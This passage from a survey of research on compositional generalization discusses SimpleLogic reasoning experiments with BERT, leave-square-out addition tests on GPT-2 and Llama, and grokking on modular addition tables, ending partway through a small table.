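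Lake and Baroni themselves write that the method works when the new task resembles the tasks in meta-training, even if the test items do not resemble the worked examples. The method had a 100% error rate on SCAN's length split and on the three structural cases in COGS, where shuffling words did not help.

### Recent models

Plain training has since beaten many of the scores from 2017 to 2020. The transformer with 6.08% errors on the lexical cases in COGS used no special method, only a long training run. By 2025, the remaining dispute was mostly about the hard cases. Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts (2025), in *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks*, compare one COGS task on which models generally succeed with another on which, they report, no current model has any success. They argue that the easy task needs a single generalization that the training data support well,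 while the training data for the hard task leave the intended answer ambiguous or even point away from it. If they are right, a score of zero on the hard task is very weak evidence that a model, old or new, cannot combine familiar parts.

They also argue that pretraining can resolve the ambiguity without spoiling the test, because a model that has read ordinary English already knows that subjects can be modified. This is almost the reverse of the worry about hedgehogs, which was that pretraining may have given the answer away by showing the model the held-out word in the held-out role. It is legitimate for a model to know that English allows a structure in general, but in a large body of web text that knowledge is very hard to separate from exposure to the held-out combination.

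Accuracy on the original SCAN, COGS and CFQ test sets would be difficult to interpret for the large general-purpose models of 2026. The test items and their answers have been public for years, so the models' training data may well include them. A useful test would need a new grammar with invented words, generated after the models' training ended.

In *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*, Peng, Uselis and colleagues raise the same doubt about CLIP, a family of models that match images to captions. With each new method, researchers report higher scores on tests of whether a model can tell which property belongs to which object. To find out whether these gains came from new pairings of property and object or from ones seen in training, Peng and colleagues built synthetic test sets in which all, some or none of the pairings had occurred in training. Accuracy fell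 steadily as the share of unseen pairings grew.

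## SimpleLogic: the same problems drawn by two sampling procedures

SCAN, COGS and CFQ test models on combinations that are missing or rare in training. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, found a similar collapse in performance when they changed only how often each problem came up, without deliberately leaving anything out.

### Facts, rules and a query

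Their task, SimpleLogic, is a small fragment of propositional logic written in template English. Each problem lists some facts about Alice, some if-then rules and a query, and the model has to decide whether the facts and rules prove the query. "False" means only that no proof exists. Here is a small example:

- Facts: Alice is happy. Alice is tired.
- Rules: If happy, then kind. If kind and tired, then quiet. If quiet, then calm. If quiet and rich, then proud.
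- Query: Alice is calm?

Forward chaining solves such problems in rounds, each time finding every rule whose conditions are all known and adding its conclusion to the facts. Round one adds "kind", round two adds "quiet", and round three adds "calm", so the answer is true and the reasoning depth is 3. The query "Alice is proud?" would be false, because nothing proves "rich". For false queries, depth measures how far back from the query a solver must trace before every possible proof has failed.

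SimpleLogic problems use 5 to 30 adjectives from a vocabulary of 150, and up to four times as many rules as adjectives. Each rule has one to three conditions, and problem depth ranges from 0 to 6. The adjectives are arbitrary labels, so knowing what "happy" means doesn't help solve the problems.

The model was BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, in a version with 12 layers. To check that it was large enough for the task, Zhang and colleagues set its weights by hand. Layer 1 parses the text, and each later layer carries out a round of forward chaining. It copies the current truth values from the conclusions of rules to the matching conditions of other rules, where a true condition gets a value between 0.8 and 1 and any other a value between 0 and 0.2. Dummy conditions that are always true fill up the shorter rules. If s is the sum of a rule's three values, the layer then computes

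10 × [max(0, s − 2.3) − max(0, s − 2.4)].

With three true conditions, s is at least 2.4 and the result is 1. With one false condition, s is at most 2.2 and the result is 0. The hand-set network solved every problem up to depth 10.

The model therefore had enough capacity, but training may still fail to find these weights. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 demonstration that further training on a logic task can even degrade a transformer whose initial weights solve that task exactly.

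### Two ways to draw a problem

Uniform sampling would be useless here, since over 99.99% of the problems would have 30 adjectives and 120 rules. Zhang and colleagues instead wrote two data generators. Rule-Priority (RP) writes the problem first and works out the answer afterwards:

1. Choose how many adjectives to use, and draw them from the vocabulary.
2. Choose how many rules to write, and fill each with random conditions and a random conclusion.
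3. Choose how many facts to give, and draw the facts and the query at random.
4. Run forward chaining to find the answer.

Label-Priority (LP) decides the answers first:

1. Choose the adjectives and the number of rules as in RP, and arrange the adjectives in levels.
2. Label each adjective true or false at random.
3. For each adjective above the bottom level, add a rule that concludes it from adjectives on the level just below with the same label.
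4. Add random rules up to the chosen number, but reject any that lead from all-true conditions to a false conclusion.
5. Make the true adjectives on the bottom level the facts, and draw a query at random. Its label is the answer.

Step 3 gives every true adjective a proof, and step 4 ensures that no false one has any.

Zhang and colleagues collected 80,000 problems per depth from each generator, 560,000 in all, and set some aside for testing. Testing a model on problems from the generator it was trained on is an ordinary random split. Testing it on problems from the other generator changes how often each problem appears but leaves the correct answers the same, much like training an Othello model on random games instead of expert ones.

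According to Zhang and colleagues, both generators give every problem a positive probability. This is clear for RP, but the published LP procedure seems slightly narrower. In LP, every provable adjective that isn't a fact has at least one rule whose conditions all come from a single level. In the example about Alice, the only proof of "quiet" combines the fact "tired" with the derived conclusion "kind", which LP would put on different levels. If LP follows the published procedure literally, it could not produce this problem, and a model trained on LP would never need a rule that mixes levels. Training on RP and testing on LP is therefore the cleaner experiment, because RP can produce every problem that LP can.

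### Accuracy by depth

This table gives BERT's accuracy in percent at each reasoning depth. Each column heading names the training data first and the test data second. LP* is a slightly altered version of LP that tends to give a query more alternative proofs.

| Depth | RP → RP | RP → LP | LP → LP | LP → RP | Both → both | Both → LP* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 97.3 | 99.9 | 98.1 |
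| 1 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 66.9 | 99.9 | 97.2 |
| 2 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 99.9 | 53.0 | 99.8 | 92.5 |
| 3 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 99.9 | 54.2 | 99.4 | 80.3 |
| 4 | 98.3 | 90.4 | 99.7 | 59.5 | 98.8 | 65.8 |
| 5 | 97.5 | 75.0 | 99.7 | 65.6 | 98.1 | 55.6 |
| 6 | 95.5 | 57.3 | 99.0 | 69.2 | 95.6 | 55.2 |

BERT appears to have nearly mastered the task on a random split, but its accuracy falls when the test problems come from the other generator. The RP-trained model drops to 57.3% at depth 6, and the LP-trained model is already at 53.0% at depth 2. When BERT was trained on data from both generators, its accuracy on LP* still fell to 55.2% at depth 6.

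Enström, Kjellberg and Johansson (2024), in *Reasoning in Transformers*, repeated the BERT experiment and found the same pattern, but some scores differed a lot. Their LP-trained model scored 92.5% on RP at depth 1, while the original scored 66.9%.

The LP-trained BERT's accuracy on RP recovers from 53.0% at depth 2 to 69.2% at depth 6, but this probably doesn't reflect better reasoning on harder problems. In the RP data that Enström and colleagues used, about 65% of queries were provable at depth 2 but only about 24% at depth 6, so always answering "true" would score about 65% at depth 2, and always answering "false" would score about 76% at depth 6. The LP-trained BERT scored below these baselines at both depths. Enström and colleagues also trained a model on LP to write out whole proofs. It scored 76.5% on RP at depth 6 while recognizing only 3% of the provable queries.

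### Counting rules instead of applying them

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to properties of a problem that correlate with its answer, which they call statistical features. Their main example is the number of rules. Adding a rule can make a query provable but can never make a provable query unprovable, so queries in problems with more rules are more likely to be true. In RP, 49.9% of queries were true in problems with 38 rules, compared with 92.7% in problems with 80 rules. A predictor that only counted rules would therefore be right most of the time on problems with many rules.

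This shortcut is inherent to the task, not a result of careless data collection, and it appears in RP, in LP and under uniform sampling. But the exact relation between rule count and answer differs across the three, so a model that has fitted the relation in RP will make mistakes on LP.

To see whether BERT used the rule count, Zhang and colleagues made a balanced version of RP. They discarded problems until half the queries were true at each rule count up to 80, while keeping each count as common as before. The RP-trained model's accuracy at depth 6 fell from 95.5% on ordinary RP to 88.3% on the balanced data. They say that only reliance on the rule count can explain this drop. That seems too strong, since balancing also makes false queries with many rules more common, and these may be harder to check. Retraining provides better evidence, because a model trained on the balanced data did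 better on LP at depth 6 (68.1% instead of 57.3%) and slightly better on ordinary RP. Its accuracy on LP was still far from perfect, so the rule count was only part of the problem.

Other features include the number of facts and the average length of the rules. Zhang and colleagues argue that nobody could list all such features, and that removing even a few together soon requires sampling too many problems. If a share p of the problems with some feature are true, a balanced set of the same size requires sampling about 1/[2(1 − p)] times as many problems. Among RP problems with exactly 15 facts, 90.8% are true, so the factor is about 5.5. Restricting these to a narrow range of average rule length raises the share to 97.5% and the factor to 20. Also fixing the number of rules at 58 raises the share to 99.1% and the factor to about 56, and this balances only one combination of feature values.

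The calculation assumes that the experimenter can only discard problems. Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, instead add and remove rules or facts to turn a problem into a near twin with the opposite answer. Adding the twins to the RP data reduced the correlation between rule count and answer from 0.28 to 0.02, and weakened most of the other correlations they measured. The number of rules that conclude the query still had a correlation of 0.13 with the answer, down from 0.49, and they warn that a network could exploit more complicated patterns. Editing is much more efficient than discarding, but it also leaves some features correlated with the answer.

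### Does failure under another sampler mean no reasoning?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT had not learned to reason. They argue that correct reasoning is the same under both generators, so a model that had learned it would do equally well on both. The results do show that BERT had not learned a procedure that works for every problem, but they don't show what it had learned instead.

A program could run forward chaining correctly for three rounds and then, if it found no proof, guess from the number of rules. It would do well on RP and badly on deep LP problems. The RP-trained BERT behaves somewhat like this, scoring 96.0% on LP at depth 3, 75.0% at depth 5 and 57.3% at depth 6. Counting rules alone would not explain its 99% at depth 2. The LP-trained model fits the three-round program less well because its accuracy collapses at depth 2, though its lack of training on rules that mix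 levels might explain some of that collapse.

Experiments on newer networks give some support to the idea of an imperfect algorithm. Vompa and Tammet trained transformers on RP with the edited twins and with step-by-step solutions as an extra training target, then tested their direct answers on LP. At depth 5, models with two, four and eight layers scored about 54%, 58% and 69%. With up to 128 layers, direct answers were nearly as accurate as step-by-step ones within the range of depths used in training. Extra layers would be unlikely to help so much if the failures came only from a misleading feature of the training data.

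They also used a probe to find the layer at which the answer becomes readable from an eight-layer model's activations. When rules had three conditions, the number of layers needed was about equal to the number of reasoning steps, as it would be with forward chaining. When rules had a single condition, it was only about the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps. That fits a method that joins "if A, then B" and "if B, then C" into "if A, then C", roughly halving the remaining chain each time. The model may have learned a mixture of the two methods. This evidence is correlational, and the need for so many layers remains unexplained, since the BERT with hand-set weights solved problems of depth 10 with twelve layers.

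The training distribution can also affect whether a network learns an algorithm. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) studies a related task, deciding whether a path connects two points in a graph. It reports that small transformers relied on heuristics when training included graphs with paths too long for the models' layers to handle, and that removing those graphs favoured learning the algorithm.

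A problem can have a positive probability and still be very unlikely to appear in training. The number of possible SimpleLogic problems has hundreds of digits, and BERT was trained on a few hundred thousand of them. György and colleagues give the example of two rules for comparing a pair of 50-bit numbers, "the left one is larger" and "the left one is at least as large". The rules disagree only when the numbers are equal, which happens about once in 10¹⁵ random pairs. A training set of realistic size will almost certainly contain no pair that separates them, even though every pair has a positive probability. The held-out answers are then not identifiable without a further assumption, and a test made of equal pairs would be unfair. SimpleLogic is less extreme, because deep problems are common in both training sets, but the same concern applies to any rare structure in them.

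### Later models and step-by-step solutions

The 2022 BERT result came from a model that had to answer without writing out intermediate steps. Enström and colleagues tried two ways of letting BART, a model of similar size, work through a proof. Writing out the whole proof did not reliably help. The RP-trained version scored 75.2% on LP overall, lower than their BERT. In the other system, BART chose one applicable rule at a time, and a conventional program applied it and updated the facts. This system scored above 99.8% whichever generator supplied the training and test problems. But the conventional program did the deduction, so the network only had to learn to pick a rule whose conditions were already among the facts.

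György and colleagues got nearly the same accuracy without outside help by training a transformer from scratch on RP problems with written-out forward chaining. It scored 100% on RP and 99.9% on LP. The same kind of model did much worse when it had to answer directly. Their problems were smaller than the originals, with at most 20 adjectives and 40 rules, and they point out that 99.9% is not an exact solution. But the training data contained all of RP's statistical features, so removing them is evidently not necessary for good transfer to LP.

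Large pretrained models show a similar gap between direct and step-by-step answers. Vompa and Tammet found that Qwen 3, an open model with about 30 billion parameters, scored above 90% on both RP and LP when it reasoned in writing. Without written reasoning, the open models they tested scored at chance on LP from depth 2 onwards.

*Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders* (Roy, M et al., 2025) extended SimpleLogic-style problems to depth 11. GPT-5, which reasons before it answers, got all of them right, even when random strings of characters replaced the adjectives. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 93% with ordinary words and about 65% with random strings. The paper varied the depth and the vocabulary but did not compare RP with LP, so GPT-5's perfect score does not come from a direct repeat of the 2022 test.

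## Addition with a block of cases removed

The two SimpleLogic generators differ in how often each kind of problem comes up. Hu and colleagues made a cruder change to the training data for ordinary addition. They removed a block of neighbouring sums, retrained a language model on the rest, and tested which of the missing sums it could still solve.

Hu and colleagues wanted to distinguish two ways a model can answer. A model that uses case-based reasoning depends on similar problems from training and fails when those are removed. A model that uses rule-based reasoning has learned the rule, so it depends little on which examples it saw. Applying a rule still requires some memorized facts, which Hu and colleagues call "unit rules". For example, adding 42 and 57 column by column requires knowing that 2 + 7 = 9 and 4 + 5 = 9. They count a model as rule-based if it needs only a finite number of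 unit rules and a training set of reasonable size can easily cover them all.

### A hole in the square

Their method, leave-square-out, starts from a table of all pairs (a, b). The experimenter picks a centre (p, q) and a side length s. The test set is every pair with

|a − p| ≤ s/2 and |b − q| ≤ s/2,

and the other pairs form the training set. With numbers from 0 to 99, a centre at (50, 50) and a side of 20, both numbers in a test sum run from 40 to 60. That removes 21 × 21 = 441 of the 10,000 pairs. Each of these numbers still appears in training with other partners, so the model meets no unfamiliar token.

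Hu and colleagues used five tasks: addition, addition modulo 113, addition in base 9, the linear function a + 2b + 3, and a word problem about finding the numbers of rabbits and chickens from their total heads and legs. Their main model was GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019. They fine-tuned it separately on each task.

On a random split with 70% of the pairs in training, GPT-2 scored 100% on every task. On the square split, it had more than 95% of the pairs to learn from, but it failed in the middle of the square and easily handled cases near the edge. This leaves a hole in a map of its accuracy. Holes also appeared when the experimenters moved the square and varied its side between 20 and 40. But when the side was 10, GPT-2 got every sum in the square right.

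The hole remained when Hu and colleagues repeated some training examples to even out how often each number and digit occurred, when they extended the range to 499 and enlarged the square in proportion, and when they trained GPT-2 from scratch on base-9 addition. Small transformers trained on modular addition also had holes, under settings that other researchers use to study delayed generalization.

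For plain addition, GPT-2's errors in the removed block are evidence against averaging as well as against the rule, because averaging across a gap in the addition table gives the correct sum however wide the gap is. If GPT-2 was interpolating, it could do so only over short distances.

### The scratchpad and 47 + 48

Hu and colleagues next trained GPT-2 to write out each column's sum and carry in a scratchpad before giving its answer. Accuracy was much higher for squares of side 20 or more, and the hole changed shape. At side 20 it became two triangles of almost zero accuracy, with their long sides along the lines where a column begins to carry.

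The model failed on 47 + 48, which falls in the smaller triangle. The first step, 7 + 8, gives 5 and a carry of 1. The second step, 4 + 4 + 1 = 9, appeared in no training example. The model succeeded on 42 + 43, which needs only 4 + 4 = 8. Hu and colleagues explain the larger triangle, which contains 57 + 58, in a similar way. They conclude that a model with a scratchpad reproduces steps from its training data and cannot generalize them flexibly.

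The success on 42 + 43 deserves more credit than they give it. The removed square contains every sum of two numbers in the forties, so in training the model never added 4 and 4 in the tens column, with or without a carry. It must have learned 4 + 4 = 8 from the units column, in sums like 14 + 24, and then applied it to the tens, as one would expect if it had learned a rule. The step 4 + 4 + 1 was missing from the training data altogether, because nothing carries into the units column.

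By the paper's definition, 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 is a unit rule that the training set should cover, so the error on 47 + 48 is weak evidence that the model had not learned how to combine columns. The error does show that the model treated the sum of three digits as a single fact to memorize, whereas a person who had forgotten that fact would add 4 and 4, then add 1.

Missing steps don't explain every scratchpad error. At side 10 no step is missing, but the scratchpad models still did worse than the ones that answered directly.

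As a remedy, Hu and colleagues propose rule-following fine-tuning, in which they put a short program for column addition in the prompt and train the model to quote each line as it carries it out. After 100 training examples with numbers of one to five digits, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 was more than 95% accurate on 12-digit sums. Meta's Llama-2-7B reached 91.1% on nine-digit sums, compared with less than 40% with a scratchpad. Because the experimenters supplied the rule, these scores measure how well a model can follow it, not whether it can discover it from examples.

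### Larger models

A larger network might rely less on nearby training cases. To test this, Hu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B from scratch on base-9 addition with numbers up to 99. It scored 92% on a random split and 30.2% on the held-out square. When they extended the range to 699 and the side of the square to 140, the random-split score rose to 100%, but the model still got a large part of the square wrong.

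Hu and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on base-9 addition, with a square containing 18.5% of all pairs removed from training. The model scored 97.5% on the square and almost 100% on a random split. The remaining errors cluster in one part of the square, which they interpret as a small hole and a sign of case-based reasoning. That interpretation seems harsh given the model's high accuracy on the removed pairs.

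The pretrained Llama-2-7B had no obvious hole in base-9 addition. Its accuracy dipped along diagonal bands inside and outside the square. Hu and colleagues then replaced the digits 0 to 8 with the letters A to I, so that 1 + 8 = 10 became B + I = BA. The model still learned its training examples almost perfectly, but a hole appeared. They suggest that the model had learned patterns in pretraining that suit ordinary digits, rather than a general ability to learn rules. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes similar evidence from other work, in which models good at standard addition did poorly with unfamiliar symbols.

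### What else the square removes

Any 19 consecutive numbers include a complete decade, such as 40 to 49. A square of side 20 spans 21 numbers on each axis, so it always removes every example of at least one pair of tens digits. With the centre at (50, 50), it removes every example of four pairs: 4 with 4, 4 with 5, 5 with 4, and 5 with 5. These account for 400 of the 441 test cases. The model can't recover the missing examples by swapping the two numbers, because the square removes both orders.

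When the square has side 10, its numbers run from 45 to 55, which includes no complete decade. Each of the four pairs of tens digits therefore appears in training at least 20 times with a carry from the units and at least 20 times without. Shrinking the square both brought the training cases closer to its middle and restored the missing digit facts. Hu and colleagues attribute the disappearance of the hole to the first change, but the second could also explain it.

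Which explanation is more plausible depends on how numbers are tokenized. GPT-2 has a single token for every two-digit number, so its input does not contain the 4 in 47 as a separate digit. The number 47 comes first in 79 training sums, which is enough for GPT-2 to learn its value. The absence of the pair "4 with 4" matters only if GPT-2 has learned to break numbers into digits. In that case it should fail on whole ten-by-ten blocks, including corner cases such as 40 + 40. Since it did well near the edge, reliance on nearby cases is the better explanation for GPT-2 when it answers directly.

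The training data were also sufficient for a model that reads whole numbers. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) points out that an addition table is a matrix of rank 2, since each entry is the sum of a part that depends only on the row and a part that depends only on the column. Any removed entry therefore follows from three others:

47 + 48 = (47 + 10) + (20 + 48) − (20 + 10) = 57 + 68 − 30 = 95.

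This calculation doesn't require digits or close neighbours, only the assumption that the two numbers contribute separately. It is therefore fair to count GPT-2's failure against the model.

Llama differs in that it tokenizes numbers digit by digit, as Maltoni and Ferrara (2023) note in the survey of earlier work in *Arithmetic with Language Models*. In the larger base-9 experiment, Llama correctly answered 400 + 388 = 788 but gave 500 for 400 + 400, where the right answer is 800. Hu and colleagues see this as reliance on closely related cases. But 388 and 400 are consecutive numbers in base 9, and both sums are inside the removed square, so they are about equally far from the training data. The sums differ in their leading digits, which are 4 and 3 in the first and 4 and 4 in the second. The square runs from 341 to 516 in base 9, so it contains every three-digit number that begins with 4.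 Training therefore included no sum of two such numbers, although it did include sums like 400 + 300.

The other errors fit this explanation. Llama usually went wrong when both numbers began with 4. It answered 501, 502 and 503 for 400 + 401, 400 + 402 and 400 + 403, getting only the first digit wrong each time. The model had seen 4 + 4 in other columns but did not apply it in the hundreds column. This is a failure to learn the general rule, but distance did not cause it.

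Missing pairs explain much less of the 30.2% score in the smaller Llama experiment. The square there runs from 44 to 66 in base 9, and the only pair of leading digits it removes completely is 5 with 5. That affects 81 of the 441 test cases, or 18%, but the model got about 70% wrong. Some other pairs had become rare, and the model already got 8% of the random test set wrong, but reliance on nearby cases probably also played a part.

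GPT-3.5 solved most of the test cases that needed a missing pair. Its square removed nine pairs of leading digits, and about 65% of the test cases needed one of them. Even if all its errors were in those cases, it got about 96% of them right. Pretraining may have supplied some of the missing facts, since 4 + 4 is 8 in base 9 as well as in base 10. That would also help explain the experiment with letters, because having learned 4 + 4 = 8 would not necessarily help a model with E + E = I.

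The same ambiguity affects a prompting experiment in the paper. Hu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 ten worked examples of base-9 addition, five random and five that differed from the question in only one digit position. In all 14 tests, the similar examples helped much more. But a three-digit example that differs in one position also contains two of the three column sums needed for the question.

### Separating distance from missing facts

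Two other experiments come close to isolating the two causes. Maltoni and Ferrara trained a small transformer to add two seven-bit binary numbers and removed every pair in which both numbers lay between 32 and 95, a quarter of the table. The training set still covered every elementary fact, because each combination of two bits and a carry still occurred in every column. Accuracy on the removed cases was 93.7%, compared with 100% on a random split. A second small model showed a similar drop.

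When they instead removed 4,096 pairs that were similar as bit strings, and therefore scattered in value, accuracy stayed at 100%. They conclude that the network converts the bits into something like a quantity, estimates the answer by regression, and converts it back. Whether or not that is right, distance in value itself modestly reduced accuracy in this experiment.

*Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* covers the opposite situation. The model learned to add numbers of up to three digits and wrote each answer backwards, starting with the units. When the experimenters excluded half of the numbers at random, it still scored 100% on sums that involved the excluded numbers. When they excluded the digit 5 from the units position, accuracy on numbers ending in 5 fell from 99.9% to 66%. Those numbers had close neighbours in training, such as 474 and 476 for 475, but the model had no practice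 with a 5 in the units column.

Both causes are real, and leave-square-out mixes them. Moving the square while keeping its size fixed would separate them. This table compares two small squares, for numbers up to 99, and two large ones, for numbers up to 499. The last two columns give the predictions for a model that relies only on nearby cases and for one that relies only on digit facts in their own column.

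| Both numbers run from | Pairs removed | Leading pair lost | Needs nearby cases | Needs digit facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 to 55 | 121 | none | no hole | no hole |
| 40 to 50 | 121 | 4 with 4 | no hole | hole |
| 200 to 300 | 10,201 | 2 with 2 | hole | hole |
| 250 to 350 | 10,201 | none | hole | no hole |

The second and fourth squares are the informative ones. Failure on the square from 250 to 350 could not be due to a missing pair of digits, because every pair remains in training in every column, with and without a carry. Distance is unlikely to explain failure on the square from 40 to 50, since GPT-2 solved a square of the same size. The experimenter should run all four squares with one token per digit and again with one token per number, because which digit pairs appear in training may not matter in the second case. Success on the fourth square would not prove that a model had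 learned column addition, because averaging across the gap also gives the right answers.

### Later uses and contrary results

Dong, Li and colleagues (2025) reran leave-square-out to test a new transformer design in *FANformer*, later published as *Reasoning is Periodicity?*. The model, also called FANformer, applies sine and cosine functions to part of each attention layer's input, which makes repeating patterns easier to represent. They fine-tuned both OLMo-1B, an ordinary transformer, and a FANformer of similar size, with about a billion parameters, on modular addition and on the linear function a + 2b + 3. Both models learned the training pairs almost perfectly. OLMo's accuracy fell to nearly zero in the middle of the held-out square, while FANformer's showed no obvious drop there on either task.

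Dong and colleagues take this as a sign that FANformer has a stronger tendency to learn underlying rules. The comparison does show that the design of the network affects whether a hole appears with these training data. It is weaker evidence about learning rules, because FANformer may just interpolate better on these two tasks. The linear function describes a flat plane, so a model could fill the gap exactly by averaging across it. Modular addition repeats at regular intervals, and sines and cosines fit such patterns well. A more telling test would use a task whose rule is neither smooth nor periodic.

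Later research has not settled whether language models add by rule. De Leeuw et al. (2025), in *Semantic Deception*, say that earlier studies of addition support both generalization and memorization. Gray reports a clear result against pure interpolation, in which a transformer inferred a rule entry that the experimenter had withheld from its training signal and that similarity to other cases could not supply.

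Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026), in *Nothing from Something*, removed a number instead of a block. They trained models of GPT-2's size on sums and differences of single digits, leaving out every problem that contained zero or had zero as its answer. The symbol 0 still appeared in answers such as 10, because each digit had its own token. The experiment therefore met Hu and colleagues' requirement that every token occur in training, but the models could not handle zero as a number until they had trained on tens or hundreds of examples of it. They had no such trouble when a different digit was held out in the same way. One possible reason is that zero is at the end of the range and has a neighbour on only one side, whereas a missing 5 lies between 4 and 6.

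*How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026) further supports the importance of missing facts. It trained machines with a spatial memory on short inputs and tested them on much longer ones. Each task has a minimum training length, below which the data lack some situation the procedure must handle. No machine trained on inputs shorter than the minimum generalized. For binary addition the minimum is 9 symbols. Machines trained on inputs of up to 5 symbols scored below 50%, those trained on up to 10 scored between 72% and 83%, and those trained on up to 20 scored between 97% and 99%. The training data with up to 10 symbols included every situation at least once, but the machines learned a rule that matched addition on the training sums and not always on longer ones.

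## Modular addition: when the split shares the task's symmetry

Modular addition is one of the five tasks in Hu and colleagues' experiments and the best-known toy task in interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their answers. The sum a + b mod p is the remainder when a + b is divided by p, so 3 + 4 mod 5 is 2. The p² possible inputs form a p-by-p table. A network trains on some cells and has to fill in the rest.

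### Grokking and the trigonometric algorithm

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in missing cells in tables like this. Every number was an arbitrary symbol, so a network could learn that 8 comes after 7 only from how the two were used in the table. Each run used a random fraction of the cells for training. On division mod 97, with half the table in training, a network got nearly all its training examples right within 1,000 steps, but it showed very little sign of generalizing until about 100,000 steps and needed close to a million to fill in the other half. The paper calls this delayed generalization grokking. It did not happen for x³ + xy² + y mod 97, where networks only memorized, even with 95% of the cells in training.

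Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what a network computes after grokking. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the pairs for p = 113 and tested it on all the others, where it reached nearly 100% after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data). From its weights they read a trigonometric algorithm:

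1. Place each number n on a circle at the angle 2πkn/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency.
2. Add the angles for a and b, using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
3. Score every possible answer c by cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is largest when c is correct.

Full turns of the circle don't change the angle, so the network needs no separate step to take the remainder. For example, 100 + 50 gives the same angle as 37, the right answer. At a single frequency, the right answer would score 1 and the best wrong answer 0.998. The network added up scores from five frequencies, which widens the gap because no wrong answer scores close to 1 at all five. When Nanda and colleagues deleted these five frequencies from the network's output, accuracy fell to chance. Deleting all the other frequencies slightly improved performance.

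Both groups split the table at random, which is still the usual practice. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) also uses a random half of the table for addition mod 97. High accuracy on random cells doesn't show which method a network uses. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites work in which different training settings produced qualitatively different mechanisms for this task. The weight analysis identifies the method. It also explains why the network succeeds on the whole table, since the score in step 3 peaks at the right answer for every a and b.

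The analysis also showed that the algorithm formed between about epochs 1,400 and 9,400, while test accuracy stayed low. Accuracy rose only afterwards, as the network lost its memorized answers. A held-out test at epoch 9,000 would therefore have suggested that the network had learned nothing general, even though most of the algorithm was in place.

But the weights of one trained network can't tell us whether a different choice of training cells would have led to the same algorithm.

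### A block removed from the modular table

Hu and colleagues tested this in an appendix. They used another group's settings, in which a one-layer transformer learns addition mod 59 perfectly from a random 80% of the table, and changed only the split. Their leave-square-out split removed from training the block where both numbers run from 21 to 37, about 8% of all cells. All five transformers they trained had a region of errors inside the block. Test accuracy rose after the networks had memorized the training data, but it stayed well below training accuracy. Hu and colleagues conclude that even in settings where grokking happens, learning the systematic rule may depend on seeing similar cases.

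The symbols start with no order, so it isn't obvious what "similar" means here. If we rename every number n as 8n mod 59, the result is still a correct addition table, since 8a + 8b = 8(a + b). The removed block becomes a scatter of separate cells, yet the problem is the same for an untrained network. So numerical closeness can't be what made the block hard, at least at the start of training. Under any renaming, 17 of the numbers still never appear with each other in training. Even after training, the numbers need not sit on a circle in counting order. At frequency 14, one of the five in Nanda and colleagues' network, the neighbours of each number are the ones 8 above and 8 below it.

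In *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a related experiment with random splits. They scrambled the rows, columns and answers of the mod 97 table in ten random ways, and all 30 runs still generalized, with a median accuracy of 100%. On tables that lacked the hidden addition structure but still had each answer once in every row and column, 24 runs ended below 0.2% accuracy. They also proved that an idealized network with one hidden layer approaches 100% accuracy on random gaps in an addition table as the table grows. The proof does not cover gaps that form a block.

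*Beyond Progress Measures* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a one-layer transformer and concludes that the distribution of training cells sets an upper limit on test accuracy. It attributes the 100% scores in earlier studies to random sampling. It states the condition for perfect accuracy in terms of numerical distance from the training cells, which has the same problem with renaming. *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer* (2025) gives the broader claim some independent support, reporting that skewed sampling led to worse generalization than random sampling with the same number of training examples.

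The training data in Hu and colleagues' experiment were probably sufficient to determine the held-out answers. *Towards Understanding Grokking* (2022) considers an ideal model that gives each number a vector and represents a pair by the sum of its two vectors. If two pairs have the same answer, their vector sums must match, and each such equation constrains the vectors. With the numbers 0 to 5 there are 21 sums, ignoring order, and 8 of them are enough to determine how all the vectors are arranged. Under this assumption, the cells outside the block easily determine the ones inside, so it is fair to attribute the failure inside the block to the transformers rather than to a lack of data.

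### A kernel that scores zero on doubles

A learner can also fail completely when far fewer cells are missing. In *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels*, Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin (2026) studied kernel methods instead of neural networks. A kernel method answers a new case by a weighted vote of the training cases, using a formula called the kernel to measure how similar each training case is to the new one. This is plain interpolation, except that their method also learns the measure of similarity. It fits the training data, calculates which changes to the input most affect the output, adjusts the measure accordingly, and repeats. Trained on a random half of the table for p = 61, it scored 100% on the other half.

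To explain when the method fails, they use the symmetries of the task, which are moves that change a pair without changing its sum:

- The shift turns (a, b) into (a + 1, b − 1).
- The swap turns (a, b) into (b, a).

Repeating the shift gives p different moves, including the one that changes nothing. Combining each of these with the swap gives p more, which turn (a, b) into (b − k, a + k) for some k. The 2p moves combine like the rotations and reflections of a regular p-sided polygon. Every pair stays in place under exactly one reflection. The swap leaves only the doubles, (a, a), in place.

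Tomàs and colleagues then trained the method on all 3,721 pairs except the 61 doubles, on which it scored 0%. When they moved a single random pair from training to test, accuracy rose to 98%. In a version with p = 53, they moved pairs together with their swapped partners, and accuracy stayed near zero however many they moved.

The table for p = 5 is small enough to show the difference. Dots mark the held-out doubles.

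| + | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | · | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **1** | 1 | · | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| **2** | 2 | 3 | · | 0 | 1 |
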